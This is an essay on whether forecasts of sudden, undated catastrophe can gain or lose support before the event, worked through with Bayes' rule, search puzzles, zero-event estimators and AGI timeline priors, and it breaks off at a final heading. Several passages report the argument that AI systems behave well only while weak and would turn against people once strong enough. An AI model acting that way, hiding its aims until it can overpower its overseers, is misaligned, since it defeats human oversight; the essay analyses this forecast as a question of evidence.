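# Can a forecast of sudden catastrophe gain or lose support before the event?

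## A forecast of one sudden event at an unknown date

Some forecasts predict a sudden disaster at an unknown date, with conditions looking ordinary until then. Suppose an engineer inspects a dam and warns the town below that the dam will one day fail all at once, with no leak or crack beforehand. Ten years later, the dam still stands. Some residents conclude that the engineer was wrong. The rest reply that she never said it would fail within ten years, and that a dam with the flaw she described would look just like this one until it broke.

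The engineer's warning is a sudden-event forecast, and its quiet record is the observation that the disaster has not happened so far. Waiting can settle the matter only if the disaster happens, and by then it is too late to leave the valley. So it matters a good deal whether anything people see beforehand, including the ten quiet years, should make them believe the forecast more or less.

Warnings about war, markets, earthquakes and AI all predict a sudden event without giving its date. A diplomat warns that one more arms shipment may start a wider war, and an economist warns that a fixed exchange rate will collapse. A seismologist warns that a locked fault will rupture, and an AI researcher warns that systems which behave well today will act against people once they are strong enough. Believing a false warning and ignoring a correct one both do harm. People who abandon a valley below a sound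 dam lose their homes for nothing, while those who stay below an unsound one could also lose their lives.

People have criticized both such warnings and the replies to them. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to replies that dismiss a warning because nothing terrible has happened yet, since they would work against any warning that somebody gave early. Commentators on the war in Ukraine, for example, argued that people who feared escalation had been wrong, because Russia had not started a world war when Ukraine received HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI systems, argued that safety advocates had also worried about smaller systems, which had turned out to be harmless.

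Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain about the warnings. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and no testable ones about earlier systems, is in their words "functionally unfalsifiable". (The three have a stake in the matter, since their critics say that their own work will destroy the world.)

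### Three questions that people run together

The townspeople are confusing three questions in their quarrel: whether the dam will ever fail, whether it will fail in the next year, and how far they should trust the engineer. The ten quiet years are relevant to all three, but they need not change the answers in the same direction.

The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of the Cuban leader Fidel Castro in his old age. Suppose a pundit announces that Castro is about to die, and a year later Castro is still alive. It is as certain as before that he will die some day. His chance of dying in the coming year has gone up a little, because he is a year older. Trust in the pundit should go down. Someone who asks only whether "the prediction failed" will miss that the same year affected these three judgments differently.

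The chance for the coming year is a hazard, which is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. An insurer's actuarial table lists the hazard of death at each age. For Castro, the essay advises starting from that table and going back to it when the pundit turns out wrong. A small hazard adds up over the years. A dam with a hazard of 2% every year will very probably survive the next year, but it has about a 64% chance of failing within the next fifty. If one townsman says "it won't go this year" and another says "it will go in our children's time", they may not disagree.

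The essay also stresses that hazards can rise, fall or stay level. Castro's rose with age. In contrast, the essay's invented character Penny Panic says before every election that one party will cancel all further elections if it wins. Nothing pushes the chance of cancellation towards certainty with each election. The essay recommends starting from a fixed chance per term and changing it only on new evidence.

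How quickly people should stop trusting Penny depends on the probability she gave. If she gave the event a 2% chance each term, a few terms without it should reduce their trust only slightly, but if she said 98%, they should lose most of their trust after one such term. The engineer's neighbours can hardly judge her forecast this way, because "it will fail one day" gives no probability. Somebody would first have to ask what chance she gave of a failure in the first ten years.

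The chance that an event ever happens can fall while the chance that it happens next rises, as in a well-known puzzle about a letter that may be in one of several desk drawers.

### How an observation changes the odds

The standard tool for such problems is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that tells a reasoner how to revise a belief after an observation. It is easiest to use in odds form, with two hypotheses side by side. Write H₁ for the engineer's forecast, H₂ for a rival hypothesis (any other account of the same dam, such as "it will never fail") and E for the observation. P(E|H₁) is the probability of seeing E if H₁ is true. Then:

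P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂))

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, from a website of mathematical explanations, gives an example in which a traveller knows that either Andrew or Betty will collect her from the airport. She has no idea which, so the odds of Betty to Andrew are 1:1. She finds a blue car already waiting, and the driver honks. Betty is half as likely as Andrew to take the blue car (1:2), twice as likely to be there on time (2:1) and four times as likely to honk (4:1). If the three observations are independent given the driver, the ratios multiply to 8:2, or 4:1, so the traveller should be 80% sure that the driver is Betty.

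The same calculation is simpler in bits, because bits are added whereas likelihood ratios are multiplied. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. The blue car is one bit against Betty, the honk is two bits for her and the early arrival is one bit for her. The total is two bits in her favour, which doubles even odds twice, to 4:1. A bit changes the odds by the same factor whether the reasoner began as a believer or a sceptic. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides zero bits and leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is.

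The rule needs starting odds, which often come from a base rate, meaning how often that kind of event has happened in comparable periods or cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who considers how common each disorder is among people like the patient before reading the test results. For the dam, the base rate would be the share of dams of the same age and type that fail in a year.

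An event can remain improbable despite strong evidence for it if its base rate is low. In another of Arbital's examples, about 1 in 100,000 blood donors has HIV, and a positive screening result is some 500 times as probable for a donor with the virus as for one without. Arbital gives no reference for these figures, so they are best taken as an illustration. A positive result provides almost nine bits of evidence and moves the odds from 1:100,000 to 1:200, which leaves the donor with only about a half per cent chance of being infected. A disaster without precedent has no base rate of its own, so people have to argue about which cases are comparable.

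Observers often can't directly measure what they care about. No instrument measures a dam's safety, so engineers watch a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the amount of water that seeps through the wall. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people try hard to improve it or use it as a target. If the dam's manager earns a bonus for low seepage readings, the readings may improve without the dam becoming safer.

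A record with no failures is also a proxy. The townspeople want to know whether the dam is sound, but they have only a count of the years it has stood.

### What it means to support a forecast

People use the word "support" in two senses, and the blood donor's case shows the difference. After the positive test, the probability that the donor is infected is only half a per cent, but that is about 500 times what it was that morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes firmness, a high final probability, from relevance, a rise in probability. A forecast can gain support in the sense of relevance and remain very unlikely, or lose support and remain very likely. Whether a sudden-event forecast can gain or lose support before the event is a question about relevance, in which an observation supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability.

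Bayes' rule gives the exact condition. For a single hypothesis H it reads:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The probability of H therefore rises exactly when P(E|H) is greater than P(E). P(E) is the average probability of the observation across all the hypotheses, each weighted by its probability beforehand. H can therefore gain probability even if some rival makes E more probable than H does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that P(E) is especially hard to evaluate because it takes in every hypothesis at once. That is a good practical reason to compare hypotheses two at a time. An observation supports H against a given rival if it raises the odds of H relative to that rival.

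Invented numbers for the dam show how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose the town considers three hypotheses: the sudden failure the engineer forecasts, a slow decay with leaks long before failure, and a sound dam. Over ten years, the town observes no failure and no leaks, which is slightly more information than the absence of failure alone.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of ten years without failure or leaks | Probability after |
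|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failure | 20% | 60% | 21% |
| Slow decay | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| Sound dam | 40% | 100% | 71% |

The average, P(E), is 56%. The observation had a slightly higher probability, 60%, under the engineer's hypothesis, so that hypothesis becomes slightly more probable. Its odds relative to slow decay rise from 1:2 to 3:1, but its odds relative to the sound dam fall from 1:2 to 3:10. Whether the ten years supported the engineer therefore depends on which alternative the hypothesis is compared with.

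If slow decay instead starts at 10% and the sound dam at 70%, with the middle column unchanged, the same ten years lower the probability of the engineer's hypothesis from 20% to about 14%. Two people can therefore agree completely on what each hypothesis predicts, reason correctly from their own starting probabilities, and still disagree about whether the decade counted for or against the forecast. Much of the argument over real forecasts is of this kind, because one side compares the forecast with the views of people who expected gradual trouble and the other with the views of people who expected none.

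One observation can support several incompatible hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an infection of unknown origin that antibiotics fail to cure. The failure counts against a bacterial cause and so lends some support to each of several viral diagnoses, even though at most one of them can be right.

The encyclopedia also gives an example, in the line of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, of two hypotheses that no observation to date can separate. Call an object "blite" if it is black and examined before some future date, say 2061, or white and not examined until afterwards. Every black raven seen so far fits "all ravens are blite" as well as "all ravens are black", so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time, and only prior plausibility can favor one claim over the other for now. Similarly, if the engineer had forecast that the dam would fail in a particular future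 year, the quiet years so far would fit her forecast as well as "the dam will never fail". Because she named no year, people can dispute how probable a quiet decade was on her hypothesis, and therefore what can be concluded from it.

### Five answers

Yudkowsky argued in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that anyone who would take an event as confirmation must take its absence as some disconfirmation, so every quiet year counts against the forecast. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* holds that early silence barely weakens a careful warning, since a careful person gives each step only a small chance of disaster. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on estimates of AI risk, a quiet record supports neither side, because it fits a model that ends in catastrophe about as well as one that ends happily. Yudkowsky and Soares, in passages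 that Barnett and colleagues quote, maintain that the safe behaviour of AI systems so far was never a real test, since companies trained them to sound friendly and they are still too weak to win a fight. Their argument relies on the several ways a proxy can fail. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* relates, from a book by Robyn Dawes, that Earl Warren, later governor of California, treated silence as a warning. In February 1942 he told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation".

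## The view that every quiet year counts against the forecast

If the dam burst tomorrow, the whole town would say the engineer had been right. According to Yudkowsky's argument, people who would count a collapse as evidence for her forecast must also believe it a little less after each year without one.

The proof takes a few lines. Let H be the engineer's forecast and E a collapse within the coming year. The probability of H today is the average of the two probabilities that the town could hold at the end of the year, each weighted by its chance of coming about:

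P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, so P(H) also equals P(H) × P(E) + P(H) × P(not E). Subtracting this from the first line gives:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)] × P(not E)

If a collapse would raise the probability of H, the first bracket is positive. As long as both outcomes are possible, the second bracket must then be negative, so a year without a collapse lowers the probability of H.

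A quiet year can lower support for the forecast much less than a collapse would raise it. Suppose the town gives the engineer's forecast a probability of 20% and gives the other 80% to a dam that never fails, and her forecast puts the chance of a collapse this year at 5%. The town should then put that chance at 1%. A collapse would raise the probability of her forecast by 80 points, to 100%. A quiet year, which is 99 times as likely, would lower it by only 0.8 of a point, to 19.2%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence on one side is balanced by a large chance of weak evidence on the other. A resident who expects to trust the engineer more by the end of the year, whatever happens, has made a mistake. Yudkowsky rejected Earl Warren's 1942 argument about sabotage for the same reason.

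The proof applies to an event and its exact opposite, but a quiet record often contains more than the absence of one event. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, ten years without a failure or a leak raised the engineer's forecast from 20% to 21%. The opposite observation, a failure or a leak, would have pointed mainly to slow decay and lowered her forecast to 18%, so the example is consistent with the proof. The absence of a disaster counts against the forecast, but the absence of leaks may support it more strongly by making slow decay less likely.

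### How much a quiet record weakens a forecast

The calculation is simplest against a single rival, "it will never happen". Everything then depends on the elapsed share, F, which is the part of the forecast's probability that lay on dates now past. If the engineer put 40% on a collapse in the first ten years, F is 40% after ten quiet years. The quiet record had a probability of 1 − F if her forecast is true, and a probability of 1 if the dam will never fail. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − F, and Bayes' rule gives:

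odds after = odds before × (1 − F)

F can only grow or stay level as time passes, so no quiet period, however long, can raise the odds of the forecast against "never". The view is correct about this comparison, but it doesn't justify any stronger claim.

The speed of the decline varies a great deal between forecasts. A forecast that gives the dam a hazard of 2% every year has an F of 18% after ten quiet years, and its odds against "never" take about 34 years to halve. If the engineer had instead said that the dam would certainly fail within ten years, with every year equally likely, her forecast's odds would have halved after five years and dropped to a tenth after nine, and a tenth quiet year would have refuted it. A forecast with no final date can keep losing odds for centuries without ever being refuted.

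An engineer who gave no probabilities may be tempted to choose F afterwards. Once ten years have passed, she can say she never expected a collapse so soon. But if she believed that, she should have told the town in the first year that it was probably safe for a decade.

### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the lost-letter puzzle, which shows how a forecast can weaken while the danger in the next period grows. An assistant puts 80% of letters into a desk with eight drawers and leaves the other 20% somewhere else. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. Somebody opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

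Each empty drawer adds one eighth to F. The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4:1, so after n empty drawers they are 4 × (1 − n/8) to 1, or (8 − n) to 2. The chance that it is there is therefore (8 − n)/(10 − n). The remaining 8 − n drawers share that chance equally, so the next drawer has a 1/(10 − n) chance of holding the letter.

| Empty drawers so far | Elapsed share F | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
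|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 88% | 33% | 33% |

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on a mathematics website, makes the result easier to see by adding two imaginary locked drawers, which stand for the 20% of letters that the assistant leaves elsewhere. The letter is now equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. As the searcher rules out unlocked drawers, each remaining drawer becomes more likely to hold the letter, including the next one to be opened. The chance that the letter is in the desk still falls, because the two locked drawers make up a growing share of those left.

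Falk and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a disaster from a Graham Greene story. Six guests take turns to pull a Christmas cracker from a barrel. Their host says that one cracker contains a bomb, but he may be bluffing. If the guests think a bomb and a bluff equally likely, the first guest has a 1/12 chance of being blown up. After five crackers have turned out to be harmless, the chance that there is a bomb has fallen from 1/2 to 1/7. Any bomb must now be in the last cracker, so the sixth guest has a 1/7 chance of being blown up. He is in more danger than the first guest was, although he has better reason to think the host was lying.

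One of the guests, Mrs Montgomery, pushes to the front because she believes the odds will never be so good again. Going first doesn't lower her risk, because before the first pull every place in the queue carries a risk of 1/12. The guests at the back only have to pull a cracker if nobody ahead of them finds the bomb.

The danger of the next step rises in these examples because each failure permanently rules out one place. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open one again. If she picks a drawer at random each time, every failure lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that she will find it in the next drawer. After seven failures, the first chance is 61% and the second is 7.6%, down from 10%. A dam with the same hazard every year is like this random search, while a dam that must fail by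 a certain age, if it fails at all, is like the orderly search. Determining whether a real danger grows with each quiet year requires evidence about that particular danger.

### How people answered the puzzle

Hardly anyone solves the desk problem unaided. Falk and colleagues gave it to 61 students, 36 at a university and 25 in high school, along with a matching problem about a tourist waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running. One question asked for numbers, and another asked only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers. The students did better on direction, with 35 correctly saying that the overall chance fell and 27 that the chance for the next step rose, but only 12 got both right.

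Their usual mistake was to keep one of the two chances fixed. In 43 of the 122 answers they kept the overall chance fixed, and in 38 they kept the chance per drawer (or per five minutes of waiting) fixed. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one student wrote. Falk and colleagues suspect that such students thought of the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knew. Some statistics teaching may have misled them. They had learned that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one, and they applied this to a search, where earlier failures do carry information.

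A picture of the desk with two locked drawers helped a good deal, and 18 of 54 new subjects answered correctly. In a later survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 48 answered correctly about the whole desk and 73 about the next drawer. However, none of these 163 people solved the bus problem that came next, which called for the same method. All were students, and the letter and the bus were things they were supposed to hope for. Falk and colleagues thought people might judge differently while waiting for something terrible, such as the return of a cancer, but they didn't test this.

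### Estimating a hazard when nothing has happened

Unlike the desk problem, the engineer's forecast includes no probabilities, so the town might try to estimate the dam's hazard from the quiet record. A dam with a 50% chance of failing each year would survive ten years only about once in a thousand cases, so the record all but rules out a hazard that high. But a dam with a yearly hazard of 1% survives ten years 90% of the time, and one with a hazard of 0.1% survives 99% of the time, so ten quiet years hardly help to distinguish between those two hazards.

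The best-known estimator comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial and that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, the average value of p is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If each year is a trial, ten quiet years give the dam a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of failing in the next one. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He believed that the Earth was 5,000 years old, which made 1,826,213 sunrises and gave a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would not rise tomorrow. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes, he added at once that this applied only to someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises.

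Laplace's rule also leaves out "never", because it treats every value of p as equally likely. The single value zero then has no probability, and no number of quiet years can give it any. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that gives a claim like "it will never happen" a positive probability. Suppose the town gives 50% to "never" and 50% to Laplace's assumption. Under Laplace's assumption, ten quiet years have a probability of 1/11, so F is 10/11 and the probability of "never" rises to 11/12, or 92%. The chance of a collapse in the eleventh year is then 1/12 × 1/12, or 0.7%, which is a twelfth of Laplace's estimate from the same ten years.

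Surgeons have a different tool for estimating how large a risk could still be when nothing has gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has suffered the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. This "rule of three" approximates the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the risk at which a clean record of that length would still occur 5% of the time. A hundred operations without a death are therefore compatible with a death rate of up to about 3%, and sixty quiet years with an annual risk of up to about 5%.

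The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, so using it as a best guess is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend that statisticians base their starting probabilities on everything they know instead of trying to be cautious, partly because different "noninformative" starting points lead to conflicting conclusions.

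### A better starting point than one half

Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives the event a probability of 1/2. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that in 1950, the first year after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%. People in 1950 had good reasons to think it less likely, which the rule does not take into account.

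Davidson (2021) tried to put such reasons back in with *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He was estimating when somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AGI need not be a disaster, but it had no precedent, and by 2020 the field of AI had gone 64 years without it, counting from the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth that researchers usually treat as the field's start. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. It also implies that the people at Dartmouth should have been 91% confident of success within ten years.

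Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a "first-trial probability" based on comparable cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His list of 11 past successes had a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he adjusted for them and cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, or about 1/300 in the first year. He also considered inventions that transform work and society, which are so rare that he thought the annual chance should be below 1/130, and well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is solved each year. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

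In Davidson's preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1/N becomes 1/(N + n) after n quiet trials. The 64 years without AGI therefore lowered the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. The elapsed share F had reached only 18% by 2020, compared with 98% on Laplace's assumption, under which a forecast of AGI had lost nearly all its odds against "never".

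A long enough record makes the starting point less important. Someone who put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1/50 in 1950 started 25 times lower than Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2. After 76 years without nuclear war, her estimate is 1/126 and the rule's is 1/78.

### What counts as a trial, and when counting starts

All of these estimators require a choice about what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48%. They disagree because the rule implied different probabilities before they had any data. Ada started with a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade,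 and Byron started with 91%.

If the seismologists divide the decade into ever smaller units, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit directly, so that after T quiet years the chance of another t quiet years is 1/(1 + t/T). This removes the arbitrary choice of unit, but they admit it still exaggerates the danger when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The rule of three doesn't depend on the unit either, since solving its equation exactly gives the same ceiling for ten quiet years as for 120 quiet months.

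The starting date can matter even more. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, Davidson found that the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% if he counted from 1956. It was 43% if he counted from 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 7% if he counted from 1800. His lower first-trial probabilities made the choice between 1956 and 2000 much less important:

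| First-trial probability | Counting from 5000 BC | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson included 5000 BC as a start date because someone could argue that people have always tried to automate their work. But counting from then gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave about 3%.

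A trial can also be an increase in research effort or computing power instead of a length of time. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had ever done as a trial, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system raised it to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 contained many more trials than they would if trials were measured in time. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model, objected that AI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability.

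Davidson's overall estimate, which averaged over these choices, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It is out of date as a forecast, and it deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, but it is still a careful estimate of how much the years without AGI show on their own. Davidson concluded that 64 years without AGI were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the chance below about 5%, someone would have needed to believe before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

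## The view that early silence barely weakens a careful warning

The 64 years without AGI barely changed Davidson's forecast because he had given each year only a small chance. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same reasoning to defend people who give warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Careful people speak up before a danger is certain, so most of their warnings will not be followed by a disaster, even if the danger is real. Listeners who count each of these warnings as a failure will have stopped listening by the time the disaster comes.

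His simplest case is a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. She accepts that 100 mg was safe but advises him not to go higher, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks she is a fraud. He takes 1,000 mg and dies.

The doctor said only that nobody had shown 100 mg to be safe, not that it would kill him, and she was right each time. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction when nothing happens.

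An invented example shows why her advice is still sound after three harmless doses. Suppose she is 99% sure that some dose up to 2,000 mg would kill this patient, and thinks the smallest lethal dose is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The first 100 mg then has a 5% chance of killing him. After the three harmless doses, she should still be 98.7% sure that a lethal dose exists, and the jump from 500 mg to 1,000 mg has a 33% chance of killing him. Although no harm followed the first three warnings, his next dose is more than six times as risky as his first, partly because the steps have become bigger and partly because the harmless doses have ruled out the low end of the range.

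But the argument works only for early silence. If the patient's dose rose gradually to 1,980 mg without harm, the doctor's confidence should drop from 99% to about 50%.

### Weapons, old age and computing power

Alexander applies the doctor's case to three real disputes. The first is about weapons for Ukraine, a subject he says he knows nothing about. He takes the people who feared escalation to mean that each new type of weapon carried perhaps a 2% risk that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, would use a tactical nuclear weapon. He compares this theory with one in which there is no such risk. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new types of weapon arrive without a nuclear strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability.

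The second dispute is about a president's age, and Alexander uses it to describe his own mistake. Republicans said in 2020 that Joe Biden had dementia, and then he debated well. They said it again in 2022, and he gave a good State of the Union address. When they said it in 2024, Alexander ignored them because he thought they had discredited themselves. But the 2022 speech was evidence about Biden's health in 2022. Alexander now thinks he should have remembered that an old man has roughly a 4% chance of developing dementia in any year, so after two years without checking there was an 8% chance that he had missed it.

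Alexander still believes that the Republican party machine would have made the accusation at every election, whether or not it was true. If so, the accusation had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and neither hearing it nor seeing it fail should have changed the 4% a year figure or anyone's opinion of Biden's health.

The third dispute is about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. In the debate over SB 1047, the earlier worries were about systems trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ operations, and the new one was about 10²⁵ (the figures are Alexander's). Alexander reasons as the doctor did. The smaller systems turned out to be safe, but nobody had yet checked the next size up. He expects the first few checks to find nothing but thinks the tenth is still worth making.

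### What each quiet step costs

Alexander's 48.5% is correct. If a forecast gives the event a chance p at every step and its rival gives it no chance, n quiet steps multiply the forecast's odds by (1 − p)ⁿ, the 1 − F of the previous section. For three steps at 2%, 0.98³ is 0.941, so even odds become 0.941 to 1, a probability of 48.5%. The table gives the remaining probability for higher values of p and more quiet steps, starting from even odds each time.

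| Chance stated for each step | After 1 quiet step | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% | 35% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

All three forecasters gave a warning at every step, and every step was quiet. Their records would be equally bad if people only counted false alarms, but the evidence against them differs widely because they gave different probabilities. A quiet step provides 0.03 bits of evidence against the 2% forecast, 0.3 bits against the 20% forecast and 3.3 bits against the 90% forecast. One quiet step therefore counts as much against the 90% forecast as about 114 quiet steps count against the 2% forecast.

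The caution that protects a forecast during early silence makes it lose support relative to a bolder forecast if the disaster does happen. A nuclear strike after the next shipment would make the odds of the 90% forecast against the 2% forecast 45 times higher.

A 2% forecast is also very hard to test. If it is true, there is still a 55% chance that thirty steps in a row will be quiet, and it takes about 150 steps for the chance of an unbroken quiet run to fall below 5%. No war is likely to supply 150 new types of weapon. The commentators who declared the fear of escalation refuted after three quiet steps were far too quick, though the people who felt that fear can't claim that their forecast passed a test.

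Alexander says that the chance of a Russian response rises as the provocations get more serious, but his calculation keeps it at 2%. With a fixed 2%, the overall danger of the next weapon falls slightly, from 1% before the first to 0.97% before the fourth, because the theory that Putin might escalate has become less probable. If the theory instead gives 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% for the four weapons, its probability falls to 47% after three pass quietly, but the danger of the next weapon rises from 1% to 3.8%. Confidence in the warning falls while the danger rises, as it did for the guests with the Christmas crackers.

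### Dangers that have to arrive eventually

Without some limit, anyone who keeps predicting disaster could use this argument as an excuse. Alexander therefore restricts it to dangers that increase along some scale and must occur at some point on it. Any drug is toxic at some dose, for example, and Putin would have to respond to some level of provocation. Penny Panic's election warnings don't meet this condition.

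Alexander gives the example of a listener who thinks the chance of a dictatorship in any one term is 0.00001%, while Penny says 90%. The listener considers her as likely to be right as he is, so he averages the two estimates and gets 45%. After three safe elections, Alexander says, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%. This is correct because three terms without a dictatorship cut the odds that Penny is right by a factor of a thousand. The listener now gives her a 0.1% chance of being right, and 90% of 0.1% is 0.09%.

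However, 0.09% is still 9,000 times the listener's original estimate. It takes about seven quiet terms before Penny's warning contributes less to his estimate than his own opinion does. His mistake was to give her even odds at the start, and three elections correct most of that error but not all of it.

The restriction also matters less than it first appears to. If Penny had said 2%, three safe elections would lower the listener's trust in her only from 50% to 48.5%, as with the weapons. A short quiet record barely weakens any forecast that states a small probability, whether or not the event is bound to happen. Inevitability and a rising scale instead support the belief that the danger still lies ahead and is growing. That belief needs separate evidence, which seismologists have tried to gather for earthquakes.

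A forecaster isn't worth listening to just because the event he predicts is inevitable. An economist who announces every year that a recession is nearly certain belongs in the bottom row of the table. After two or three years without one, his listeners should go back to the base rate of recessions. He deserves hardly any credit when one finally comes, since his forecast was bound to be right eventually.

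The risk in Alexander's examples builds up in different ways. If 250 mg of the drug did the patient no harm, a second 250 mg next month should be safe too, because the first ruled out any lethal dose below it. A good year for an elderly president does not make the next year safe, because he faces a new risk every year. Ukraine could be like either example. If Putin has a fixed line in mind, more of the same missiles add no danger once he has tolerated the first batch, but they do add danger if each delivery is a new occasion for a rash decision. The 2% calculation assumes a new risk with each delivery, while the comparison with the doctor assumes a fixed line. Under either assumption, his tolerance of one weapon does not show that he would tolerate a much more provocative one.

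### Whether there is a threshold at all

Many readers objected that the essay assumes what is in dispute. Experience shows that people eventually die, and toxicologists have seen many overdoses, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems crossing a line beyond which they become catastrophic. If no such line exists, it is wrong to describe the absence of catastrophe so far as "not yet".

Alexander partly answers this. He says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists carry out attacks, so the only real question is when it becomes dangerous. This is a good answer for dangers of that size. But many of the disputed warnings are about AI taking control of the world or killing everyone, and a person can be sure that AI will one day help a criminal break into a bank without thinking it will ever do either. Milder dangers are easier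 to call inevitable, but their inevitability gives less support to the extreme forecast.

Alexander's calculation about Ukraine is more careful than his prose on this point. He gives half of the starting probability to a Putin who would never escalate over weapons deliveries, so he leaves open whether a threshold exists within that range. Someone could do the same for AI by giving some probability to "no catastrophe at any level of computing power" and raising it after each harmless system, but Alexander doesn't do this in the essay.

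A threshold can also exist and be irrelevant because nobody will ever reach it. Alexander remarks that even water is toxic at a high enough dose, but a doctor who gave a warning before every glass would be a nuisance. He also points out that a nuclear attack on Moscow would certainly start a world war. That proves a threshold exists, but the debate was about missiles and fighter jets, not a nuclear attack. The people in it needed to know whether the threshold lay within the range of things Western governments might do, and Alexander doesn't answer that in the essay.

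The rising scale is also open to dispute. Some readers thought Penny had a better case than Alexander allowed, since a politician who wants to end elections might fill more offices with loyalists each term and so get closer every time. Others doubted that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, because the people who defend computer networks will have more powerful AI too. Both objections are reasonable, and the absence of a catastrophe so far can't settle either. They depend on how a would-be dictator gains power and on whether better tools help attackers or defenders more, which people can study directly.

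### Warnings without a number

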